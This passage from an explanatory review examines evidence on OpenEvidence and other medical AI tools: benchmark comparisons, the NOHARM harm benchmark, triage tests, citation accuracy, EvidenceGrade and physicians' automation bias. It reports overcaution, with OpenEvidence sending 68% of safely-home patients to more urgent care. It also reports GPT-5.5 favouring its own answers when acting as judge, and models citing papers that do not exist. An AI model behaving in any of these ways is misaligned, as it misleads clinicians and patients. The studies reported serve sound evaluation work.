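The physicians also may not have been able to judge accuracy in this way. They had no reference answer, and they took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and give five verdicts. Agreement between physicians who saw the same pair was weak. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the qualities and was 0.09 for ease of checking.

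Two-thirds of the physicians saw no citations but still had to judge which answer had better sources. OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis, 38.8 points, was on that question. These physicians may have been reacting to guidelines named in the text. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general-purpose models, partly because of its layout and references. The study is good evidence that specialists prefer OpenEvidence's answers on questions like these, but weaker evidence that those answers contain fewer errors.

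### NOHARM and the potential for harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often a patient could come to harm if a doctor followed the AI's advice exactly. They have since updated the benchmark with 2026 models.

The researchers chose 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a specialist answers a doctor's written question from the record without seeing the patient. They altered details to protect privacy and made ten variants of every case by changing facts that should not affect the advice. Language models then suggested possible actions, good and bad, which physicians condensed to 4,249. Three physicians rated each action on whether its benefit outweighed its harm and how badly a patient could suffer if a doctor got it wrong.

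In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's weaker answer was to give the dose with preventive medication and a slower infusion. Recommending the dose is an error of commission, while leaving out the referral would be an error of omission.

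The score combines both kinds of error. Suppose a patient needs ten actions, and a tool recommends eight, of which six are right and two are wrong. Its precision, the share of its recommendations that are right, is 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the needed actions that it included, is 6/10 = 0.60. The F1 score is a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

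The scoring so far treats forgetting a leaflet the same as forgetting an emergency referral. NOHARM corrects this by giving each action a weight of 1, 8 or 24, depending on whether an error would cause mild, moderate or severe harm. Suppose one of the ten needed actions has a weight of 24, three have a weight of 8 and six have a weight of 1, for a total of 24 + 24 + 6 = 54. Suppose also that the two wrong recommendations could each cause only mild harm, so each has a weight of 1.

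If the plan includes the severe action, two moderate ones and three mild ones, its six right actions weigh 24 + 16 + 3 = 43. Precision is then 43/45 = 0.96, recall is 43/54 = 0.80 and F1 is 0.87. If it leaves out the severe action but includes all three moderate ones and three mild ones, its six right actions weigh 27. Precision is then 27/29 = 0.93, recall is 27/54 = 0.50 and F1 is 0.65. Both plans contain six right actions out of eight, but the second could leave the patient in serious danger. The weights were chosen partly for convenience. The researchers picked 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of the systems stayed stable around those values, and did not measure severe harm as 24 times worse than mild harm.

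The main analysis covered 20 language models and four widely used retrieval-based clinical tools. Depending on the system, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among the four. This supports them as a group but doesn't show that OpenEvidence or any other product is the safest. Changing irrelevant details lowered every system's score, though the clinical tools lost less than the general-purpose models.

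Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system did better, but it still left about two-thirds as many patients at risk. Doing nothing is easy to improve on, because a doctor had thought every case worth a specialist's time. A more useful comparison is with doctors working without AI, who scored lower than doctors with AI in the study's randomised trial.

Errors of omission, which a doctor can rarely catch by checking citations, made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The count of omissions is probably somewhat high, because the grading software often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. The percentages describe how risky the written advice would be as a complete plan, not how often real patients were injured.

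Several of the researchers consult for Google, Google DeepMind or Meta, so they had no obvious reason to favour the clinical tools. In a press release promoting the study's finding about which tools physicians chose, OpenEvidence noted that the benchmark had not been peer reviewed and recommended "a grain of salt".

### Why the comparisons disagree

The three studies differ in almost everything that could affect their results. The table's dates for Vishwanath and colleagues are based partly on Prasad's *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*.

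| | Vishwanath and colleagues, published version | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Exam questions, HealthBench, 100 real queries | 620 OpenEvidence queries, 187 HealthBench items | 100 specialist consultations, 1,000 variants |
| Who judged | Answer key, AI models, 12 clinicians | 149 physicians matched by specialty | Software applying physicians' ratings |
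| Access to clinical tools | Web browser, according to the preprint | Programmatic | Programmatic, with some browser tests |
| Dates of testing | Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | June 2026 | April to June 2026 |
| Ahead | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools as a group |

The type of question is a likely explanation. As iatroX notes, the 100 queries in the *Nature Medicine* study came from doctors using a general-purpose model at NYU, while the 620 came from OpenEvidence's own users. People learn what a tool is good at and choose their questions to match. Some of the OpenEvidence questions are simple look-ups, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a mass, which suit a system that searches the literature.

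An older comparison of five systems illustrates how much the choice of questions can bias a test. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) included ChatRWD, which runs a new study on demand. The test used only questions that could be answered by a study comparing groups of patients, the kind ChatRWD runs. It also excluded questions about dosage, which doctors often ask.

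But question type can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Vishwanath's and Feng's teams both used HealthBench. On that benchmark, OpenEvidence scored below every general-purpose model in Vishwanath's study but above them all in Feng's, where it led by 14.1 points on accuracy. The teams sampled different items, but that alone is unlikely to have reversed the ranking.

The scoring also differed. Vishwanath's team had AI models mark each HealthBench answer against a list of required points, whereas Feng's physicians chose between two answers. Marks given against such a list can change a lot when the method changes. OpenEvidence scored 74.3% in the preprint, where GPT-4.1 was the only marker, and 62.6 in the published version, where three models marked the answers. UpToDate fell from 75.2% to 61.3. The general-purpose models' scores also dropped by about ten points, even though the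 models were newer, but the clinical tools came last in both versions.

Using AI judges instead of physicians doesn't seem to reverse the result either. Feng's team gave the same pairs of answers to three language models, which generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but disagreed on the others. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Scoring answers against a list of required points may still reward different qualities from choosing between two answers, and no one has yet scored the same answers both ways.

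The test dates probably matter more. Vishwanath's team tested OpenEvidence in September 2025 and UpToDate Expert AI that November. Each tool's MedQA score is the same in the preprint and the published paper, so the researchers probably didn't retest the tools on it, although they replaced all three general-purpose models with newer ones. If so, the published table compares clinical tools from autumn 2025 with general-purpose models that came out months later. That would have widened the gap, but general-purpose models from 2025 were already ahead in the preprint.

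Prasad calls the *Nature Medicine* paper obsolete because its newest results were four months old when it was published. The same problem affects the studies that favour the clinical tools. OpenEvidence announced new models within three months of Feng's test, and the makers of general-purpose models release new versions too.

How researchers access the tools may matter just as much. Vishwanath's team typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but reached the general-purpose models through an API, which lets one program send questions to another. Feng's team used APIs for every system, and Wu's team relied mainly on them. Wu's team also tested some clinical products by hand in a browser, and every product tested both ways scored lower by hand. The browser tests ran in April and May and the API tests in May and June, so software updates could explain some of the difference.

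A tool's score could depend on whether researchers test it through its website or its API. Feng's team used OpenEvidence's API partly because copying from the website can cut off text or spoil its formatting. A website may also run with different settings from the API, though none of the three studies establishes that. A company usually has to grant API access to a clinical tool, so it may know that the tool is being tested. Doctors mostly use the website or the app, so the lower browser scores are more relevant to them unless copying faults caused the difference.

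Test date and access method together most plausibly explain the conflicting results, because the clinical tools lost in the older browser tests and won in the newer API tests. The studies can't separate the two effects. Researchers would need to put the same questions to every system in the same week, through both the website and the API, and have the same people judge the answers. Such a test still wouldn't measure patient outcomes, and Ghassemi told Spichak there is insufficient evidence that any of these systems improves them.

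### Deciding how urgent a case is

Triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care, has clearer right and wrong answers than most clinical questions. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 960 prompts based on 60 short written patient cases. Half of the prompts described clear cases and half borderline ones. The researchers also varied the patient's background, the context and whether the case included objective clinical data.

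OpenEvidence gave a recommendation for 449 of the 480 clear cases, and 71.3% of those recommendations were correct. If the 31 missing answers count as failures, it got about 67% of the clear cases right. Refusing to answer may be better when the information is inadequate, and all of OpenEvidence's refusals were in non-emergency cases that described only symptoms.

Most of OpenEvidence's mistakes were overcautious. It underestimated the urgency of 12.5% of emergencies, but recommended too much care for 68% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home. In an earlier study using the same benchmark, ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, missed 51.6% of emergencies. The researchers did not retest ChatGPT Health alongside OpenEvidence, so part of the difference could be due to the timing of the tests.

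OpenEvidence underestimated a quarter of the emergencies when the prompt gave only symptoms, but none when it also included objective findings. The share of home cases it rated as more urgent than they were also fell, from 78.7% to 57.8%. Doctors normally have these findings, but they have to type them in. A doctor who enters only "chest pain, 54-year-old man" is using the tool under the conditions in which it underestimated a quarter of emergencies. Too much caution can also do harm, since it can send healthy people to crowded emergency departments and lead doctors to ignore the warnings.

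### The company's perfect exam scores

OpenEvidence announced in 2025 that its AI had scored 100% on the US Medical Licensing Examination. When Vishwanath's team tested the public website that September, it answered 89.6% of the MedQA questions correctly. The two tests used different questions and perhaps different versions of the software, but a doctor who read the announcement would have expected a higher score.

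In September 2026 OpenEvidence again claimed a perfect score, this time on MedQA itself, with a model called Darwin. Bruce distinguishes Darwin from the three production models introduced with it. TechTarget names them as Osler, Sackett and Snow, and describes Osler as an upgrade to the model behind the existing service. Darwin's score therefore does not measure the answers that doctors get from Osler.

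The claim is also hard to reconcile with the company's response to the *Nature Medicine* study. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, the company had called that study's benchmarks, which included MedQA, "clearly ill-equipped to judge clinical decision support tools". Contamination could inflate Darwin's score just as it could inflate Gemini's, and any mistakes in the answer key would make a perfect score more suspicious, because a model would have to repeat them to get full marks. The company wrote in a blog post that an answer is good if it helps a physician make a better decision. That is a sensible standard, but MedQA can't show whether a model meets it, because no physician uses the answers.

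Exam writers also do much of the doctor's work in advance by picking out the relevant findings and listing possible answers, one of which is best. If the melanoma case were an exam question, a model could earn full marks by choosing "stop nivolumab" from a list. In practice, the doctor also has to arrange the allergy referral, order blood tests and tell the patient which symptoms mean she should go to an emergency department. A multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model would leave out these steps, and omissions accounted for most of the severe errors in NOHARM. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already answered all but 13 of 500 MedQA questions correctly, so there was little room for MedQA scores to show further improvement.

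## Do the cited sources support the answers?

OpenEvidence's citations almost always lead to real papers. But nobody seems to have published a large test of whether the papers cited by OpenEvidence or its competitors support their answers. Tests of other AI systems suggest that unsupported claims are much more common than invented papers.

### Four things to check

Before relying on a citation, a doctor needs to know whether the paper exists, whether the answer attributes it correctly, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether it applies to the patient. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, a guide to checking AI's claims, warns that a genuine citation can still be irrelevant, insufficient or overstated. A statement can be true even if the cited article doesn't contain it.

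*Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence* (Navarra, Ikramuddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 75-year-old man with memory problems and about 100 microhaemorrhages, which are tiny old brain bleeds visible on MRI. He probably had cerebral amyloid angiopathy, in which protein deposits weaken the brain's blood vessels. OpenEvidence estimated his risk of a symptomatic brain haemorrhage at about 5–7% a year. A specialist among the co-authors estimated the risk at about 1.2% a year for patients with only microhaemorrhages. If the yearly risk stays constant, the five-year risk is about 6% on the specialist's estimate and 23–30% on OpenEvidence's. The difference could affect whether a doctor prescribes a blood thinner.

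The case report doesn't include OpenEvidence's references, so suppose the figure came with a citation to a cohort study, with a working link and the correct authors, journal and year. But the study counted every new haemorrhage, including silent ones that only a scan can detect, so it doesn't support a claim about symptomatic ones. Its participants had also all had a major haemorrhage before, which this man had not, so the result wouldn't apply to him even if the answer had reported it correctly. A doctor who clicks the link only to check that the paper is real would miss both problems.

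Human authors make such mistakes too. The case report cites a study of ear, nose and throat cases for the 1.2% figure, probably because of a numbering error.

### Existence and attribution

In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 150 standardised prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They found no confirmed fabrications, but three abstracts had attribution errors, or about one per 1,660 citations. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. They did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's clinical claims.

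A much smaller study of hypospadias, a birth defect of the urethra, had a similar result. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations, but only five of ChatGPT-4o's 33 and three of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40. They classed none of Gemini's citations as fabricated, but 34 were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up. They classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations as fabricated.

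Invented references used to be common when general-purpose models answered from memory. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, put 216 real questions from clinicians to GPT-4 in 2024. The answers contained all the critical points for 83% of the questions, but librarians could confirm only 60 of the 162 references they checked, which GPT-4 had supplied without being asked. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 49.34% of citations had fully correct bibliographic details, although even a typing error counted as a failure. The researchers call this an upper bound on reliability because they didn't check whether the papers supported the claims.

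OpenEvidence probably avoids invented references because its software retrieves a paper before citing it. Philip and Kurian write that retrieval overcomes hallucination and that the links let users verify the information. But they compared OpenEvidence with ChatGPT on only "a few" questions, gave no figures and didn't report checking any citation against its source. Retrieval ensures that there is a paper to open, but the model can still misread it, and the systematic review of early OpenEvidence studies found that this sometimes happens.

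In Martyniuk and McNeil's cervical screening test, just over half of OpenEvidence's references were from the past two years, compared with 22% of UpToDate's. Recent references help if a guideline has just changed, but they are not necessarily better, because the best trial on a question may be twenty years old.

### Support for the sentence

Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, note that researchers often measure how closely an AI's output agrees with human judgement without directly testing whether the underlying documents support that output.

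Researchers can automate much of this checking. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a system called SourceCheckup that generates medical questions like those people post in online forums and collects a model's answers and sources. It then splits each answer into statements and compares each one with the sources. The researchers used it on five leading models, with 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. The AI that did the checking agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another, which makes the method credible. Those models are now old, but researchers could test a clinical tool the same way if they had the full text of the papers it cites.

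A more recent test covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) estimates that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. The overviews cited many commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline, so the support rate may be different for a tool that searches medical journals.

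The same study found no relationship between the overviews' accuracy, scored against physicians' lists of points, and how well the cited sources supported them, possibly because a model can state a correct fact it learned in training and then cite a page that is only loosely related. An unsupported sentence may therefore still be true, but a doctor can't use the cited source as evidence for it.

*Evidotes* (2026) reports better results for a research prototype that adds scientific evidence and personal accounts to people's health posts. An independent doctor reviewed 50 claims and found that individual quoted sources directly supported 43 of them (86%). Five others combined information from several sources, and counting these as supported raises the rate to 96%. The last two had only a tenuous connection to their sources. Both rates are probably higher than they would be for a random sample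 of claims, because the quotations had already passed an automated check.

Even if sources supported 96% of cited claims, about a third of answers with ten cited claims would contain at least one unsupported claim, assuming errors are independent. OpenEvidence's rate could be higher or lower than 96%.

Physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues preferred OpenEvidence for its sources and ease of checking, even when they could not see the citations. But Feng and colleagues asked them which answer was "easier to verify" and did not ask them to verify it. The physicians spent about two minutes on each comparison, so few can have opened the papers.

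### Fit with the patient

OpenEvidence agreed with the treating doctor on the main decisions in the microhaemorrhage case. It gave the same diagnosis, suggested the same drug for the patient's memory and advised against the antibody treatments that the doctor also ruled out. Navarra and colleagues think the tool would have been very helpful to a trainee or a non-specialist.

Several of OpenEvidence's mistakes came from applying general knowledge to a patient it didn't fit. It gave a cholesterol target for "secondary prevention", which here means preventing another stroke, but the man had never had one. The target may well come from a sound guideline for stroke patients. OpenEvidence also described his mental decline as subacute, meaning it had developed over weeks or months, although his memory problems went back two years according to the prompt. A doctor could catch both errors by comparing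 the answer with the patient's history, without reading any papers.

OpenEvidence also rarely checked whether the prompt was complete. For example, it accepted a spinal fluid result without asking how the laboratory had measured it. This is only one case, and the specialist who criticised the answers knew they came from OpenEvidence, so the case can't show how often such mistakes happen.

In *Promise or Precaution*, the clinicians also found that searches from the United States gave answers that fitted management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere did, even though every query named the clinician's institution and location. Answers about children can also lack regional sources. The clinicians scored OpenEvidence at 75% for argument and evidence and 88% for accuracy, so they may have found some answers correct but poorly argued.

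### EvidenceGrade

OpenEvidence (2026) launched EvidenceGrade on 10 July to show doctors how strong the evidence behind an answer is. Nadler, the company's founder, explained the process in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. It produces a letter grade based on the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they bear on the question.

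| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews or well-conducted prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes |
| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
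| D | Case reports, laboratory research or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

The feature builds on GRADE, which BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017) calls the most widely adopted tool for grading the quality of evidence. GRADE rates the certainty of a body of evidence on a particular outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the rating if, for example, the studies are prone to bias, disagree with one another, are too small to give a precise estimate or involve patients unlike those in question. According to the GRADE Working Group, reviewers should rate each important outcome, harms as well as benefits, and base the evidence tables on systematic reviews. A blood thinner could therefore have high-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes but low-certainty evidence on bleeding in people with microhaemorrhages.

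A single letter can't express that difference. iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE* lists other limits that OpenEvidence has acknowledged. The search may miss relevant studies, and the software may count several papers on the same patients as independent evidence. iatroX competes with OpenEvidence, but its account is fair to the company, which calls the feature "a starting point" and a complement to formal reviews.

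More importantly, the grade applies to the papers, which the answer may misreport. The imaginary cohort study of brain haemorrhages could be excellent research and earn an A, but the sentence citing it would still be wrong about symptomatic bleeding. The relevance score might reflect the mismatch with the patient, but only if the doctor had entered that the patient had never had a major haemorrhage. An answer with an A can also be incomplete. In a rare disease, case reports may be the only evidence, so a D doesn't prove that the advice is bad.

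Doctors could also misread the letters because other organisations use them differently. An A from EvidenceGrade is not a recommendation. According to a Mount Sinai library guide, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention, gives an A to services it recommends with high certainty of a substantial net benefit.

Nobody outside OpenEvidence appears to have published a test of EvidenceGrade, and the company's announcement gives no accuracy figures. In a good test, trained reviewers would grade the evidence for the same questions without seeing the software's grades. It would also help to know what share of answers gets each grade. In *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, only 14% of 13,440 bodies of evidence from Cochrane reviews had a high GRADE rating, and 54% were rated low or very low. If most OpenEvidence answers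 got an A, its standard would probably be more lenient than GRADE, though doctors may also ask more about well-studied treatments.

Pennic presents the feature as a way to spare physicians from checking sample sizes and author biases themselves. It could help them decide which answers need a closer look. But if they don't open the paper because of a good grade, they won't see whether the answer misrepresents it.

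### The time it takes to check

The answers in the study by Lotan and colleagues averaged 33 citations each. A doctor might need one minute to open and read an abstract, ten minutes to read a full paper, and three minutes to find and read the passage behind a particular claim.

| What the doctor reads | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every full paper | 33 × 10 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| Every abstract | 33 × 1 minute | 33 minutes |
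| The passages behind the two claims that decide the treatment | 2 × 3 minutes | 6 minutes |

If we also assume that an ordinary search would have taken the doctor ten minutes, and that getting and reading the tool's answer takes one, the tool saves nine minutes. Checking two claims uses six of those minutes, and checking four would make the tool slower than the search. Reading every abstract would take more than three times as long as the tool saves, or about 20 hours a month at the average of 37 queries.

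These times are guesses. A simple dosing question may produce a much shorter list, and several citations may lead to the same paper. But reading everything would be impractical even for a doctor who read twice as fast. US law on decision-support software is concerned with whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and a doctor given links to 33 papers still lacks the time to do so.

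Doctors who use UpToDate don't normally read all its references either, but its authors have done that for them. With a generated answer, the doctor has to do at least some of the reading herself. Hospital librarians could do some of the checking, as the Vanderbilt team already answers clinicians' questions from the literature. However, UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* states that librarians do not have access to the service as of 2026, although the Toronto reviewers evidently used the version for registered users.

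A doctor can realistically check two claims before an important decision, but they have to be the right two. In the microhaemorrhage case, a doctor considering a blood thinner should check the yearly bleeding risk and the warning against such drugs, which the specialist considered overstated. A doctor who knows little about the disease might instead check the diagnosis, which was correct.

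## What do doctors do with the advice?

Doctors write better plans when they can consult an AI, but in experiments they leave out much of its good advice and follow some of its bad advice. Most of these experiments used general-purpose models and written cases, so there is much less evidence on how doctors use reference tools such as OpenEvidence.

### The NOHARM randomised study

Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with cases from their NOHARM benchmark, which scores a plan by how much harm its errors could do. They recruited 105 physicians through social media and the mailing lists of academic medical centres, and analysed the work of 101, excluding two who did not finish and two who were extreme outliers in the time they spent on each case. All 101 were attending physicians, meaning they had completed their training, and nearly all worked in internal medicine, family medicine or emergency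 medicine. Forty-seven of the 101 used AI daily or often, and 19 used it rarely or never.

Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions.

| Condition | What the physician could use | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Internet searches and references such as UpToDate, without AI tools | 202 |
| AI-assisted | A chat window with GPT-5.4, and no other AI | 202 |
| Any resource | Anything, including general-purpose models and OpenEvidence | 202 |

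In this crossover design every physician works under every condition, so the results can't differ just because one group had better doctors. But one case can influence the next. A physician who sees GPT-5.4 list follow-up appointments may start listing them in her next case without AI, which would make the AI look less useful than it is. Wu and colleagues varied the order of the conditions and adjusted for it.

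Physicians scored higher in both AI conditions than in the conventional one (adjusted P < 0.05). Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but Wu and colleagues call the improvement modest. The gap was larger when they compared plans by whether the physician had used AI (P < 0.001). That comparison is weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement, because the physicians who chose to use it may have been more skilled or had cases that suited it better.

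Of the 101 physicians, 29 never sent the GPT-5.4 assistant a message. Each of them had two AI-assisted cases, so physicians wrote at least 58 of the 202 AI-assisted plans without consulting the AI. The other 72 sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not score higher.

Even with AI, physicians scored below many AI systems working alone. One reason is that they often left out GPT-5.4 recommendations that specialists had rated as appropriate. But they also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4.

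A simplified example without harm weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a patient needs ten actions. The physician lists five of them and no wrong actions. The AI lists seven, four of which the physician also listed, plus one wrong action. F1, the benchmark's combined measure of precision and recall, is twice the number of right actions listed, divided by the sum of the number of actions listed and the number needed.

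| Plan | Right actions | Actions listed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 5 | 5 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Physician who adopts one of the AI's extra actions | 6 | 6 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| AI alone | 7 | 8 | 14/18 = 0.78 |
| Everything from both | 8 | 9 | 16/19 = 0.84 |

As in the study, the physician who adopts one suggestion improves her plan but still scores below the AI. She would have scored best by accepting every suggestion, including the mistaken one.

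Physicians in this study would have scored better by accepting all of the AI's advice than they did by choosing which advice to follow, which is awkward for anyone who wants doctors to check it. The result holds only where the AI is strong and its mistakes are mostly omissions, as they were on this benchmark. The scoring also measured only harm to patients, so a doctor who orders every test an AI suggests may gain points here while wasting her patient's money and time.

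The study also can't show why physicians left recommendations out. They may have rejected a suggestion, not read that far, or thought it too obvious to write down. Because the grading software often missed implied actions, a family doctor who always books a follow-up visit could lose points for not mentioning it. Some of the apparent under-use may therefore reflect what physicians wrote down rather than what they would do.

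The cases were outpatient consultations, mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to hospital patients or routine visits. The results also may not apply to reference tools, because GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model and the study did not evaluate citations.

An earlier randomised trial had a similar result with hypothetical cases. According to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025), physicians with a chatbot made significantly better management decisions than those with only conventional resources. The chatbot group's answers carried a risk of mild to moderate harm in 3.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the other group, but the risk of severe harm was nearly the same. The chatbot group also took almost two minutes longer per case, which is a lot in a 15-minute appointment, and doctors under pressure may not take the extra time.

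### Which tools the physicians chose

In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) reports a lead over all other external AI tools in the any-resource condition, 22.3% of plans against 19.8%, and presents it as evidence of physicians' trust. That condition had 202 plans, so the lead is only about five plans (45 against 40) and could easily be chance.

The word "external" also excludes the study's own GPT-5.4 assistant, which physicians seem to have used more than OpenEvidence. Wu and colleagues counted 222 plans for which a physician messaged the assistant at least once. The 72 physicians who used it had two AI-assisted cases each, so that condition can account for at most 144 of the 222. The conventional condition allowed no AI, so the remaining 78 or more almost certainly came from the any-resource condition, where they would make up at least 39% of plans. This figure is an inference from the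 published counts, and physicians may have used the assistant mainly because it was close at hand. The figure still weakens the claim that physicians with a free choice prefer OpenEvidence to general-purpose models.

Physicians may also choose tools that don't help them. In an exploratory analysis, Wu and colleagues found that only some of the tools physicians chose were associated with better plans. The analysis can't establish which tools helped, because physicians may have chosen different tools for easy and difficult cases.

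### Advice that confirms a decision

In the Mayo Clinic's five-case study of OpenEvidence, Hurt and colleagues (2025) found that the answers mostly reinforced decisions the primary-care physicians had already made.

Five cases show that the tool can give usable answers to ordinary questions, but they are far too few to estimate how often it gives bad ones. If a tool misleads doctors in a proportion *p* of cases, the probability that five independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)⁵, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 45%. Nobody suggests that OpenEvidence misleads doctors almost half the time, but five good answers are compatible with that rate.

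Agreement is also hard to interpret. If the physicians' plans were all sound, a good tool would have agreed with them, but so would a tool that agrees with everything. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases in which the physician's first plan is wrong, and a record of whether the answer changed her mind. Confirmation can still be useful, for instance when a doctor worries that a guideline has changed since she last read it. But a doctor who asks "is drug A right for this patient?" has included her plan in the question, and might get a different answer if she asked which drug is best.

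### Ratings with and without knowing the source

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against OpenEvidence's claim, in its press release, that physicians need only a few queries to judge whether an AI is good enough for medical use. The researchers asked five physicians at an Israeli teaching hospital to use GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence on questions about their own patients. The physicians were mid-career and had no formal training with language models. Three worked in paediatric fields, one in obstetric anaesthesia and one in internal medicine.

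In the first stage, each physician put five clinical questions to all three systems, with up to ten follow-up questions per case, and rated the final answers from 1 to 5. The physicians knew which system had written each answer. In the second stage, each physician submitted five new questions and received four answers to each, three from the AI systems and one from a researcher who had searched the literature without AI. All four answers had a similar layout, length and style, and the physicians did not know the source of each one.

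The median rating of the AI answers was 4 in both stages (P = 0.90), so knowing the source made no detectable difference. In the blinded stage, physicians rated the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but the overall ratings did not differ significantly. With nine comparisons in the same analysis and only 25 human answers, some of these differences could be due to chance.

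A more worrying result is that the citations had little effect on the ratings. Of the papers that GPT-o1 cited, 65% did not exist, yet the physicians were no less satisfied with its answers. OpenEvidence invented no references, but the physicians did not rate it higher for that. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias as an explanation.

A simpler explanation is that the physicians did not open the references. They rated whether an answer was reliable and useful, which did not require looking up a paper. An answer with invented references can also be correct, and the study did not measure accuracy. Because the hospital's ethics board did not allow the physicians to rely on the answers for treatment, they had less reason to check than a doctor about to write a prescription. Still, five physicians rated answers about their own patients as reliable without noticing that most of the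 sources were invented, so they had not verified those answers.

The ratings also fit with what Hurt and colleagues found. The physicians gave the AI answers a 4 for relevance, clarity and reliability, but the median rating for whether an answer contained new information was only 3, the middle of the scale. They seem to have liked the answers even though they often learned little from them.

These results date from early 2026 at the latest and come from older models, but the models' age matters less here than in a test of accuracy because the study measured what the physicians noticed. Because five physicians each rated many answers, their ratings also provide much less independent evidence than 150 ratings from different people would.

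### When the advice is wrong

Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. In a 2023 study that Wu and colleagues cite, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of a supposed AI, which suggested the wrong category for 12 of the 40 test images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
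|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced groups did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap arises because correct suggestions improved accuracy, so these figures overstate how much wrong suggestions hurt compared with working alone.

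Written advice can have the same effect. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT. One group saw the recommendations unchanged, and the other saw them with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the score on those cases fell by more than 20 points, because the average covers all six.

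All of these physicians had taken a course in using AI, so training did not fully protect them. The trial used a higher error rate than doctors would normally meet, which could have exaggerated the total harm. It could also have made the physicians more suspicious, because someone who notices one serious mistake is likely to read the next answer more carefully. When errors are rare, doctors get fewer warnings. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that accurate systems can increase the risk from the mistakes that remain, because doctors become less likely to catch them.

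Neither experiment tested a reference tool. Citations could make a wrong recommendation easier to catch, because a doctor can check it against the cited guideline, but they could also make it more convincing to a doctor who doesn't check.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Doctors leave out good recommendations in one study and accept bad ones in another. These are separate mistakes, and the same doctor can make both. Suppose a doctor would be right in 70 of 100 decisions on her own, and the tool is right in 90. When they disagree, say she accepts 40% of the tool's good advice and 60% of its bad advice.

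| Her first plan | The tool's advice | Decisions | Right after she reads the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 77 |

With the tool, she is right 77 times, more than her 70 alone but well below the tool's 90. She gets 15 decisions wrong by ignoring good advice and three by following bad advice. She makes both mistakes because she is poor at telling good advice from bad. If she could always tell, she would be right 95 times.

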